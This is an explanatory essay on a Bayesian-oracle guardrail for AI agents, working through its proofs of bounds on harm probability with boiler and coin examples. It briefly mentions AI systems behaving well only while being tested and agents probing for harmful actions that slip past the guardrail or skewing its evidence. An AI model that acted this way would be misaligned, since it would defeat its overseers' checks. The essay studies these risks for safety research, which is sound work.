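# Bounding the probability of harm by the worst case over plausible hypotheses in a Bayesian oracle

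## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An AI agent chooses and carries out actions, such as sending emails, running code or moving money. One way to make an agent safer is to have a second system check each action the agent proposes. The second system estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is low enough. This kind of check is called a guardrail.

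The probability that an untried action will cause harm is hard to estimate because nobody knows for certain how the world will respond to it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cautious way to make this estimate. Its guardrail uses many competing hypotheses about how the world works, whereas most systems rely on a single best one. The guardrail rejects an action if harm is highly probable under any hypothesis that remains plausible given the evidence.

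### Why check each action

Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour before release. They run a model through benchmarks and hire people to provoke it into misbehaving, which is known as red-teaming. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and the Mila institute, thinks the law should require such tests. But in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he also calls them "spot checks". He argues that although a failed test reveals a problem, a passed test is much weaker evidence of safety, because the conditions of use may differ from those of the test and attackers may try things the testers never thought of. He worries most about an AI system recognising the test and behaving well until it ends.

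*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper also gives an example that involves no deliberate attempt to cause a failure. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while road conditions stay the same. Once other drivers get used to the cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them, and the million miles would then be evidence about conditions that no longer exist.

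Checking an action at run time requires showing only that this action is safe in the current situation, given everything observed so far. This is a narrower problem than certifying the agent in advance, which would require showing that it is safe for every input it could ever receive, and the number of possible inputs is astronomical. Bengio and colleagues expect the narrower problem to be more tractable, which seems right, but the guardrail has to solve it again for every action while the agent waits.

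Checking for harm at run time does not solve the problem of unfamiliar situations, because the system that estimates harm can also be wrong in them. The proposal adds a way for that system to account for its own uncertainty.

### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Most machine learning produces one model that fits the data well. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts a neural network to make the observed data as probable as possible. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio objects that many explanations may fit the same data equally well, and that nothing in this training objective makes the network account for the others once it has fit one of them.

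More data may not settle which hypothesis is right. Suppose two quantities always rise and fall together. The first may cause the second, or the second may cause the first, and even a very long record of the two may fit both hypotheses perfectly. The difference shows up only when someone directly changes one of the quantities. An agent's actions are changes of this sort, so the agent is liable to run into the ambiguity when it matters.

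Bengio (2023) illustrated this in a December talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, with the example of a robot facing two doors. Two theories fit everything the robot has recorded. Under the first, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, the cake is on the left and nothing much happens on the right. A robot with only the second theory goes left, and its calculations show no danger, while a robot with both theories goes right, where nobody dies under either.

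With two theories the choice is easy. With a vast number of them, one needs a way to keep track of how seriously to take each, and Bayesian probability supplies it. A *hypothesis*, in the sense that matters here, is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, which also gives each action a probability of harm. Every hypothesis starts with a *prior weight*, the probability it has before any data come in. Each one also has a *likelihood*, which is how probable the actual observations are if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior weight*, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

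$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{P(i)\,P(D \mid i)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P(D \mid j)}$$

Here $i$ labels a hypothesis, $D$ is the observations so far, $P(i)$ is the prior weight and $P(D \mid i)$ is the likelihood. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses so that the posterior weights add up to 1. If two hypotheses start at 0.5 each, and the observations have probability 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second, then the first ends up with a weight of 0.75 and the second with 0.25.

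The prior weights are partly a matter of choice. In his February 2024 post, Bengio suggests treating hypotheses as computer programs of any length and giving a program whose description takes $L$ bits a prior weight proportional to $2^{-L}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones. He leaves the length unlimited so that the collection will include the correct explanation, or at least the best one a human could come up with.

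Let $H$ be a variable that equals 1 if the event designated as harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The *context* is the situation in which the agent proposes to act, including its current state and the relevant history. For a given action in a given context, each hypothesis yields a *harm probability*, the probability that $H = 1$ if that hypothesis is true. The proposal assumes that one of the hypotheses is the *true hypothesis*, the one that generates the observations. The guardrail needs the true hypothesis's harm probability, but nobody knows which hypothesis is true.

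### From the average to the worst case

A natural response is to average the harm probability over all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and reject the action if the result exceeds a threshold. Bengio offered this as a first, very simple scheme in the 2023 talk. Towards the end of the talk, he pointed out that the correct theory might be the only one that predicts danger, in which case the average would be small however dangerous the action was. He mentioned a possible remedy, searching among the theories with high probability for one under which the action is a catastrophe.

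Two months later, the February post proposed the remedy as a rule that the AI should not take an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. The correct hypothesis explains the data well, so it should be among the plausible ones. Therefore, if a search through all the plausible hypotheses finds none that predicts major harm, the correct one does not predict it either, and the action can go ahead.

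The plausible hypotheses are like a committee whose members each hold a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody can tell which, and that member may be in the minority about whether an action is harmful. The committee could therefore approve a disaster by majority vote, but not if any credible member can veto the action.

The earlier post puts its threshold on the joint probability of a hypothesis and harm, which combines how credible the hypothesis is with how dangerous the action would be if it were true. The paper's worst-case rule separates the two. The guardrail first uses posterior weight to select which hypotheses count, then compares the highest harm probability among them with a *rejection threshold*, written $C$.

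Between the two came a broader framework. In May 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues, with Bengio among the authors, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that aim at quantitative safety guarantees, and they listed his February post as a central example. Every member of the family has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
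- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In the Bayesian proposal, the collection of weighted hypotheses serves as the world model, and the variable $H$, with a limit on its probability, serves as the specification. The verifier is the calculation that bounds the probability of harm from each action. The strongest guarantee the framework allows is a formal proof that the system always obeys its specification. It also allows weaker ones, such as an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that converges as computing power grows. Bengio is seeking roughly this weaker kind of guarantee.

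The paper, which has seven authors, appeared as a preprint in August 2024 and was published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. It contains proofs and a small simulation, but no system that anyone could attach to a real agent, because it assumes a *Bayesian oracle*, a system that returns posterior weights and conditional probabilities on request and does not itself act.

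In an Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, co-author MacDermott (2024) expected many readers to object that getting the oracle is the hard part. He agreed with them, and thought that Bengio probably would too. He described the goal as closer to a safety case that involves proofs than to a formal proof of safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.

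That is a large assumption. The rule is still worth working on because Bengio thinks neural networks could learn to approximate the oracle, and that the approximation would improve with more computing power even if the data stayed the same. More computing power makes matters worse in most accounts of how AI goes badly wrong, but here it would tighten the safety check, provided the approximation improves in the places that matter. The paper works out what one could guarantee if the oracle existed.

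### One action and three hypotheses

An example with invented numbers shows how much the average and the worst case can differ. Suppose an agent running a heating plant proposes to raise the pressure in a boiler, and harm means that the boiler bursts. The gauge has shown normal readings all week, and three hypotheses about it remain: it is accurate, it reads a little low, or it has jammed and the real pressure is already close to the limit. The rejection threshold $C$ is 0.05.

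| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Weight × harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gauge accurate | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2. Gauge reads low | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 3. Gauge jammed | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.0080 |

The last column adds up to 0.0107, so the average harm probability is about 0.011. This is well under 0.05, so a guardrail that averages allows the action. The third hypothesis accounts for about three quarters of the total, but its weight of 0.01 reduces a harm probability of 0.80 to a contribution of 0.008, which is too little to change the decision.

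A worst-case check uses only the highest harm probability among the hypotheses counted as plausible. If the third hypothesis is one of them, that probability is 0.80 and the guardrail rejects the action. If the gauge is accurate, which is far more likely on these numbers, the worst-case guardrail has blocked something almost perfectly safe. But the averaging guardrail allows the action, which has a four-in-five chance of bursting the boiler if the gauge is jammed.

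The result in this case depends on whether the third hypothesis counts. Without it, the highest remaining harm probability is 0.02, so the worst-case check allows the action, just as the average does. But if every hypothesis counted, however small its weight, the guardrail would block almost everything the agent proposed, because a collection as large as the one Bengio has in mind will nearly always include some far-fetched hypothesis under which the action is a disaster. If the minimum weight is set too high, it may exclude the true hypothesis, and then the argument for the worst-case check fails, because it assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the guardrail uses. This leaves the question of how little weight a hypothesis can have and still count.

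## What can be guaranteed when observations are independent and identically distributed?

With enough data of the right kind, the true hypothesis would end up with almost all the weight, so the minimum weight a hypothesis needs to count as plausible would hardly matter. Bengio and colleagues first prove this for observations that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every observation comes from the same distribution and none influences the others, as with repeated tosses of one coin.

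An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because what it observes next depends on what it has just done, and if it learns along the way, its behaviour changes too. To get i.i.d. data from an agent, one could fix its policy (its way of choosing actions), run it many times and pick individual steps at random from the recordings. Bengio calls the case without the i.i.d. assumption "more realistic", but the proofs for the i.i.d. case are much shorter and make it easy to see which assumptions matter.

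There are three more of these assumptions:

- The collection of hypotheses is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Computer programs qualify, since each is a finite string of symbols.
- The true hypothesis, written $i^*$, is in the collection and has a prior weight above zero.
- The hypotheses are distinct, so no two of them give the same distribution of observations.

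### Why the weight ends up on the true hypothesis

Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis $i^*$ tends to 1 and that of every other hypothesis tends to 0 (Proposition 3.1). So after some number of observations $N$, the true hypothesis always has the highest posterior weight. $N$ depends on the particular observations drawn.

The proof relies on a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob published in 1949 with little more than an outline of a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies the details. Suppose that nature picks the true hypothesis at random, using the prior weights as probabilities, and then generates an endless sequence of observations from it. The argument then goes as follows:

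1. The posterior weight of any given hypothesis is a *martingale*, which means that its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must settle down to a limit. The limit here is the probability of the hypothesis given the whole infinite sequence.
2. The infinite sequence identifies the true hypothesis. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each event tends to its true probability, and because the hypotheses are distinct, only one of them matches all the frequencies.
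3. Given the whole sequence, the true hypothesis therefore has probability 1 and every other hypothesis has probability 0.

Doob's theorem covers a truth that nature picks at random, whereas the user of a guardrail cares about the one hypothesis that is actually true. This is where countability enters. Let $F_i$ be the probability that the posterior fails to converge on hypothesis $i$ when $i$ is true. Doob's theorem amounts to

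$$\sum_i P(i)\,F_i = 0.$$

None of the terms can be negative, so each must be zero. Since $P(i^*)$ is positive, $F_{i^*}$ must be zero. In an uncountable collection, such as all possible biases of a coin, each hypothesis may have a prior weight of zero. Miller concedes to the theorem's critics that one then cannot tell whether convergence holds for any particular hypothesis.

Such an $N$ exists because the true hypothesis's weight tends to 1, so from some point on it stays above half. The other hypotheses then have less than half the weight between them, so none of them can have more weight than the true one.

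### How many observations it takes

Proposition 3.1 gives no indication of how large $N$ is. One can get some idea by comparing the true hypothesis with a single rival $i$. Write $D_t$ for the first $t$ observations $z_1, \dots, z_t$, and $P_i(z)$ for the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to an observation $z$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(i^*\mid D_t)}{P(i\mid D_t)} = \log\frac{P(i^*)}{P(i)} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{P_{i^*}(z_s)}{P_i(z_s)}.$$

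The left-hand side is the log-odds of the truth against the rival. It starts at the prior log-odds, and each observation adds a term. The average size of this term is the *relative entropy* of the two hypotheses, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(i^* \,\|\, i) = \sum_z P_{i^*}(z)\,\log\frac{P_{i^*}(z)}{P_i(z)}$$

It is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so on average the log-odds rise by a fixed amount per observation and the odds grow exponentially.

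Suppose a coin is fair, and the rival hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.6. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the *nat*. Each head lowers the log-odds of the fair coin by 0.182 nats and each tail raises them by 0.223, so the average gain per toss is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 against the fair coin, it starts 6.91 nats behind and needs about 338 tosses to catch up on average. But luck matters a lot on this scale. The standard deviation of the log-odds after 338 tosses is about 3.7 nats, so there is still roughly an even chance that the biased hypothesis is ahead. It takes about 1,100 tosses to bring that chance down to 1 in 100. (This figure uses a normal approximation.)

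Closer rivals take much longer to rule out. Against a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.51, the average gain is 0.0002 nats per toss, and the same prior odds take about 34,500 tosses to overcome. Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of tosses. A better way of scoring the evidence would not help much. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that no *e-process* (a general kind of running measure of evidence against a hypothesis) grows faster in the long run than the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule uses.

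Bengio and colleagues leave the rate of convergence open. They suggest that the central limit theorem would give a rate if the variances of the individual terms in the log-odds had a common finite upper limit. That would limit random variation in the log-odds. But with infinitely many hypotheses, some rivals may be arbitrarily close to the truth, and the truth's average gain over them per observation could still be tiny.

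Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, constructed an example in which predicting with the most probable hypothesis does far worse than predicting with the posterior average. The true hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and its rivals give heads probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. All the hypotheses start with equal weight. After each toss, the error is the squared difference between the true probability of heads and the probability given by the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. With $2^m$ hypotheses, the expected sum of these squared errors over all tosses is at least $(2^m-5)/84$, which is roughly 12,500 for about a million hypotheses ($m = 20$). Predicting with the posterior average instead gives a total of at most about 14.

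Most of the error in this example comes very late, but the error at any one late toss is small, because a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.5001 predicts the coin almost as well as the true one does. That is good enough for forecasting tosses, but a guardrail needs the harm probability, which is a separate part of each hypothesis. Two hypotheses can make almost the same predictions about the data while one gives an action a harm probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.9. So a guardrail that relied on the leading hypothesis could be badly wrong about harm for as long as the wrong hypothesis leads.

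### The product rule

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues derive for the i.i.d. case does not rely on the leading hypothesis. For an action in its context, which together are written $x$, it looks for the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability:

$$\tilde\imath \in \arg\max_i \; P(i\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x, i, D)$$

It rejects the action if the harm probability under $\tilde\imath$ is above the threshold $C$. The posterior weight helps select the hypothesis but is not used in the comparison with $C$.

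Proposition 3.3 states that after $N$ observations, the harm probability under $\tilde\imath$ is at least as high as the harm probability under the true hypothesis. It follows from Lemma 3.2, which covers any bounded function $f(i)$ that is never negative and may also depend on the data. Take a time after $N$, when $i^*$ has the highest posterior weight, and let $\tilde\imath$ maximise $P(i\mid D)\,f(i)$. Then

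$$P(i^*\mid D)\,f(\tilde\imath) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\imath\mid D)\,f(\tilde\imath) \;\ge\; P(i^*\mid D)\,f(i^*).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no hypothesis has more weight than $i^*$, and the right-hand one because $\tilde\imath$ has the largest product. Dividing by $P(i^*\mid D)$, which is positive, gives $f(\tilde\imath) \ge f(i^*)$. Setting $f(i)$ equal to the harm probability under $i$ proves the proposition. The same $N$ works for every action and context because it depends only on the posterior weights.

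In the boiler example, the jammed-gauge hypothesis has the largest product, 0.008, so the rule selects it. The harm probability under that hypothesis is far above the threshold, and the rule therefore rejects the action. Bengio's February version compares the product itself with the threshold and would have allowed the action, since 0.008 is below 0.05.

The proof fails if the hypotheses are not distinct. Suppose two hypotheses always assign the same probabilities to the observations and disagree only about harm. No amount of data will change the ratio of their weights. Say the true hypothesis settles at a weight of 0.05 and gives the action a harm probability of 0.5, while the false one settles at 0.95 and gives 0.03. The products are 0.025 and 0.0285, so the rule picks the false hypothesis and keeps allowing an action that has an even chance of causing harm, however much data arrives.

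Ambiguity of this kind, as with the two quantities that always rise and fall together, was a reason for keeping several hypotheses, but the i.i.d. theorem assumes that it does not occur.

### What the theorem adds

Bengio and colleagues take Proposition 3.3 to mean that, with enough i.i.d. data, one can treat the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible as an upper limit on the real danger. This is correct, but the proof suggests that the proposition supports this rule less than it seems to, a conclusion they do not draw.

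After $N$, the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight is the true one, so anyone who knew that $N$ had passed could look up its exact harm probability. The product rule would give only an upper limit, which is sometimes useless. For example, if the action is perfectly safe, the harm probability under the true hypothesis is zero, and so is the product. The rule will then pick some rival with a positive harm probability, even if that rival has a weight of one in a trillion. If the rival's harm probability is above $C$, the guardrail blocks the action.

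In practice nobody can tell whether $N$ has passed, because that depends on which hypothesis is true and on future observations. Even a long lead does not show that $N$ has passed. In the coin example, the biased hypothesis may well lead for hundreds of tosses although the coin is fair.

So the product rule can only be useful in practice before $N$, when the leading hypothesis may be wrong. In the boiler example, a guardrail that used only the leading hypothesis, that the gauge is accurate, would allow the action. The product rule rejects the action, which is the right decision if the gauge has jammed.

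But Proposition 3.3 does not apply before $N$, and a small change in the weights can make the rule fail. If some weight moves from the jammed gauge to the accurate one, so that the jammed gauge has 0.002 instead of 0.01, its product falls to 0.0016, just below the 0.0018 of the gauge that reads low. The rule then selects the gauge that reads low, gives a harm probability of 0.02 and allows the action, although the action is just as dangerous as before if the gauge has jammed.

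One part of the proof does hold at every stage. The selected hypothesis always has the largest product, with or without $N$, so as long as the true hypothesis has some posterior weight,

$$P(H=1\mid x, i^*, D) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tilde\imath\mid D)}{P(i^*\mid D)}\;P(H=1\mid x, \tilde\imath, D).$$

In the altered boiler example, if the gauge really is jammed, the ratio of the weights is 0.09 to 0.002, or 45, and the upper limit on the probability of harm is 45 × 0.02 = 0.9. The true probability is 0.8, so the inequality holds, and a guardrail that used this limit would have rejected the action. However, calculating the limit requires the posterior weight of the true hypothesis, or at least a value that the weight is unlikely to fall below.

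## What can be guaranteed when observations depend on the past?

The posterior weight of the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to fall below a small fraction of its prior weight, even if every observation depends on everything that happened before. Bengio and colleagues use this bound to derive their main result, a limit on the probability of harm that also applies to an agent acting in the world.

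### Why an agent's observations are not independent

An agent's observations depend on its past actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, discuss a system that imitates a software company's sales representative and emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, so a tactless first message affects all later replies. They also compare two driving agents. One gets a new car whenever it crashes, so its trips are like repeated trials. The other has only one car, so a crash changes everything it observes from then on.

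The agent's learning also shifts the mix of actions and results in its data, even if the world stays the same. A guardrail has a similar effect, because the results of the actions it blocks never appear in the data.

A hypothesis therefore has to describe whole histories. Given the first $t$ observations $D_t$, hypothesis $i$ assigns probability $P_i(z\mid D_t)$ to the next observation $z$, and the probability of a history is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Bayes' rule applies as before. Bengio and colleagues still assume that there are countably many hypotheses and that the true one, $i^*$, has a prior weight above zero, but they no longer require the hypotheses to be distinct.

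When observations depend on the past, the posterior may never settle on the true hypothesis. For example, if two hypotheses differ only about what lies behind a door that the agent never opens, the ratio of their weights never changes. But a worst-case guardrail can still work, as long as the true hypothesis always keeps enough weight to be among the hypotheses it checks.

### The inverse weight of the true hypothesis

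The proof follows the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight,

$$W_t = \frac{1}{P(i^*\mid D_t)}.$$

If the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.001, $W_t$ rises from 2 to 1,000. By Lemma 4.1, $W_t$ is a *supermartingale*, which means its expected value after the next observation is never higher than its current value.

One can check this on two hypotheses with equal prior weights, so that $W_0 = 2$. The true one gives outcome 1 a probability of 0.5 and the rival gives it 0.8. There are two possible results after one observation:

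| Outcome | Probability under the true hypothesis | Posterior weight of the true hypothesis | Inverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.385 | 2.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.714 | 1.4 |

The inverse weight averages exactly 2, its starting value. The weight itself averages about 0.55, up from 0.5, so the true hypothesis gains weight on average even though outcome 1 counts against it.

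The general proof has the same structure. Let $\bar P(z\mid D_t)$ be the average prediction of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior weights. In the example it is 0.65 for outcome 1 and 0.35 for outcome 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of the true hypothesis by its own prediction and divides by the average prediction, so the inverse weight changes the other way round:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\frac{\bar P(z\mid D_t)}{P_{i^*}(z\mid D_t)}$$

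The true hypothesis generates the observations, so outcome $z$ occurs with probability $P_{i^*}(z\mid D_t)$. In the expected value, this probability cancels the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1}\mid D_t] = W_t \sum_{z:\,P_{i^*}(z\mid D_t)>0} \bar P(z\mid D_t) \;\le\; W_t$$

The last step holds because the average predictions add up to at most 1. They add up to less than 1 only if some rival gives a positive probability to an observation that is impossible under the true hypothesis. Every probability in the proof is conditional on the past, so the proof holds however the observations depend on each other.

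In Doob's theorem, the true hypothesis was drawn at random and the martingale was the weight itself. Here the true hypothesis is fixed, and the inverse of its weight cannot rise on average. Statisticians have long known the underlying fact. The ratio $W_t/W_0$ is a *Bayes factor*, which compares how probable the data are under two accounts, here the average of all the hypotheses and the true one. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes the relationship between Bayes factors and martingales as well known.

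### Why the weight rarely collapses

If a quantity is never negative and cannot rise on average, it can rarely become very large. For a single moment this is Markov's inequality: if the average is $m$, the probability of a value of $\lambda$ or more is at most $m/\lambda$. But a guardrail runs all the time, and the weight of the true hypothesis might collapse at any point. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, covers all times together. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) presents it as the extension of Markov's inequality to supermartingales. For $W_t$ it gives

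$$P\Big(\sup_{t} W_t \ge \lambda\Big) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). We can think of $W_t$ as the fortune of a gambler who plays games that are fair or worse, and who stops as soon as the fortune reaches $\lambda$. Stopping cannot make such games profitable, so the expected final fortune is at most $W_0$. If the gambler reaches $\lambda$ with probability $p$, the expected final fortune is at least $p\lambda$, so $p$ is at most $W_0/\lambda$.

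Bengio and colleagues apply this with $\lambda = 1/(\delta P(i^*))$, where the *failure probability* $\delta$ is the chance, over the data the world may produce, that the guarantee does not hold. Since $W_0 = 1/P(i^*)$, the right-hand side becomes $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight (Proposition 4.2).

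In the earlier coin example, the hypothesis that the coin is fair started at odds of 1 to 1,000. If the coin is fair, the probability that those odds ever fall below about 1 to 100,000 is at most 1%. This bound holds for any number of tosses, and it no longer requires knowing how close the rival hypothesis is to the true one.

Proposition 4.2 leaves almost no room for improvement without further assumptions, as a small example in the paper's appendix shows. There are two hypotheses. The true one gives the first observation a probability of $\delta$ of being 1, while the rival is certain that it will be 1. All later observations are fair coin tosses under both hypotheses, so they carry no information. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the limit is 0.0005. With probability 0.05 the first observation is a 1, and the weight of the true hypothesis drops to

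$$\frac{0.01\times 0.05}{0.01\times 0.05 + 0.99} \approx 0.000505.$$

The weight then stays there permanently, so it ends up within about 1% of the limit with exactly the probability that the proposition allows. One unlucky outcome early on can permanently lower the weight of the true hypothesis, because nothing that happens later distinguishes it from the competing hypothesis.

### A weak bound on harm

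The limit on the true harm probability at the end of the i.i.d. analysis contained the unknown posterior weight of the true hypothesis in its denominator. Proposition 4.2 allows one to replace that weight with $\delta P(i^*)$. For an action in its context $x$, this gives Proposition 4.3, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all times and all $x$:

$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D_t) \;\le\; \sup_i \frac{P(i\mid D_t)\,P(H=1\mid x,i,D_t)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

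A guardrail based on this bound would compare the largest product of weight and harm probability with $C\,\delta\,P(i^*)$. Bengio's February 2024 proposal compared the same product with a threshold, so Proposition 4.3 in a sense justifies that proposal if the threshold is small enough.

The denominator usually has to be very small. In the boiler example, suppose the jammed gauge is the true hypothesis and started the week with a weight of 0.1, and small fluctuations in the readings have since reduced this to 0.01. With $\delta = 0.05$, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The largest product of weight and harm probability is 0.008, so the bound is 1.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. Even the hypothesis that the gauge is accurate, which gives the action a harm probability of only 0.001, contributes 0.0009/0.005 = 0.18, enough to block the action at a threshold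 of 0.05. The bound is safe, but using it would block nearly every action.

### The plausible set

The stronger bound avoids the division by using the posterior weights only to select hypotheses and leaving their harm probabilities unchanged.

Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, so that $i^1$ has the most, $i^2$ the next most and so on. The *plausible set* contains each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of itself and all the hypotheses ranked above it:

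$$I^{\alpha}_{D_t} = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n\mid D_t) \ge \alpha \sum_{m\le n} P(i^m\mid D_t) \Big\}$$

The fraction $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the *plausibility level*. A smaller $\alpha$ admits more hypotheses. The weights get smaller and the running total gets larger further down the ranking, so once a hypothesis fails the condition, all below it fail too. A guardrail with an exact posterior could therefore go down the list and stop at the first failure.

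For the boiler the calculation looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gauge accurate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2. Gauge reads low | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| 3. Gauge jammed | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set of plausible hypotheses excludes the jammed gauge, so the guardrail allows the action. Lowering $\alpha$ to $0.005$ brings the jammed gauge into the set, and the guardrail then rejects the action.

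The set is finite even if the collection is infinite, by an argument from a proof by Cohen and colleagues. The $n-1$ hypotheses ranked above the one in place $n$ each have at least as much weight as it does, so its share of the running total is at most $1/n$. It can therefore be in the set only if $n$ is at most $1/\alpha$. At a plausibility level of 0.05, the set contains at most 20 hypotheses.

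The plausible set always contains at least the leading hypothesis. A plain cutoff, which admits every hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$, would be simpler but could admit none, leaving the guardrail with nothing to check. For example, if a million hypotheses have equal weight, none passes a cutoff of 0.05. The plausible set also contains every hypothesis that would pass the plain cutoff, because the running total never exceeds 1.

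The main result, Proposition 4.4, follows from this. Suppose $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$. By Proposition 4.2, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$. The weight is then always above $\alpha$, so the true hypothesis is always in the plausible set. The published proof argues this for one time at a time, but the argument holds for all times together because Proposition 4.2 bounds the lowest weight the true hypothesis ever has.

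As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, its harm probability cannot exceed the highest one in the set. So if $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all times $t$ and all $x$,

$$P(H=1\mid x,i^*,D_t) \;\le\; \max_{i\in I^{\alpha}_{D_t}} P(H=1\mid x,i,D_t).$$

This is Proposition 4.5, and it is the reason for the worst-case rule, which rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds $C$.

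Most of the argument comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who defined the same kind of set for a system that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when its leading models disagree. They used the same supermartingale to prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. The guardrail paper, which Cohen co-wrote, credits their theorem. The earlier system used the lowest probability that any model in the set gave to an action, so it acted without help only when every model gave the demonstrator some chance of taking that action. The guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any model in the set gives.

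The worst-case rule also handles the case where the product rule failed for lack of distinct hypotheses. The true hypothesis settled at a weight of 0.05 in that case, so with $\alpha = 0.01$ it stays in the plausible set. Its harm probability of 0.5 makes the worst-case rule keep rejecting the action, without ever having to identify which hypothesis is true.

### What the guarantee covers

Proposition 4.5 covers all actions at once because it holds whenever the true hypothesis stays in the set, and that does not depend on which action is checked. While the true hypothesis is in the set, any action that passes the guardrail has a true harm probability of at most $C$, however many others the agent tried first. The agent therefore gains nothing by searching for a harmful action that passes. If each check instead had its own independent 1% chance of being wrong, an agent that could try a thousand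 harmful actions would find about ten that passed. The guarantee requires an exact posterior, since an agent could search for the places where an approximate one is wrong.

An agent might also try to influence the evidence by choosing actions whose results will make the true hypothesis look bad. Lemma 4.1 limits this. If all the hypotheses agree on how the agent chooses its actions, those choices cancel in Bayes' rule, and only the predictions about results affect the weights. The expected inverse weight of the true hypothesis after each result is then no higher than before, so no sequence of choices can push that weight below $\delta P(i^*)$ with a probability of more than $\delta$. The bound may not hold if the agent knows something about the coming results that is missing from the recorded history. Its choices would then be evidence, and hypotheses that ignored this would describe the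 data incorrectly.

The failure probability $\delta$ applies to a whole run of the system, not to each bound separately. If $\delta$ is 0.01, every bound is correct throughout at least 99% of runs. In the others, the true hypothesis drops out of the set at some point and may stay out, as in the example where only the first observation carries information. The guardrail could then be wrong about the same danger repeatedly, with no sign that anything had changed. Another hypothesis in the set may be just as pessimistic about the action, so harm does not necessarily follow, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

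For a given $\alpha$, the failure probability is at most about $\alpha/P(i^*)$. Suppose the boiler's gauge really has jammed, and that hypothesis started with a weight of 0.1. The chance of it ever being excluded is then at most about 5% with $\alpha = 0.005$, and about 50% with $\alpha = 0.05$. The worst-case rule still has a sharp cutoff, so at $\alpha = 0.005$ it would allow the action if the weight of the jammed-gauge hypothesis fell to 0.002, just as the product rule did. But the theorem shows that if the gauge has in fact jammed, the chance of such a fall is at most 0.002/0.1, or 2%.

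### The prior weight nobody knows

To get a chosen failure probability $\delta$, a developer has to set $\alpha$ below $\delta P(i^*)$. But $P(i^*)$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and nobody knows which hypothesis that is. I think this is the main weakness of the theorem's conditions in practice.

Cohen and colleagues list it among the main weaknesses of their result. They advise setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth, but say that estimating that weight is "something we cannot offer general guidance on".

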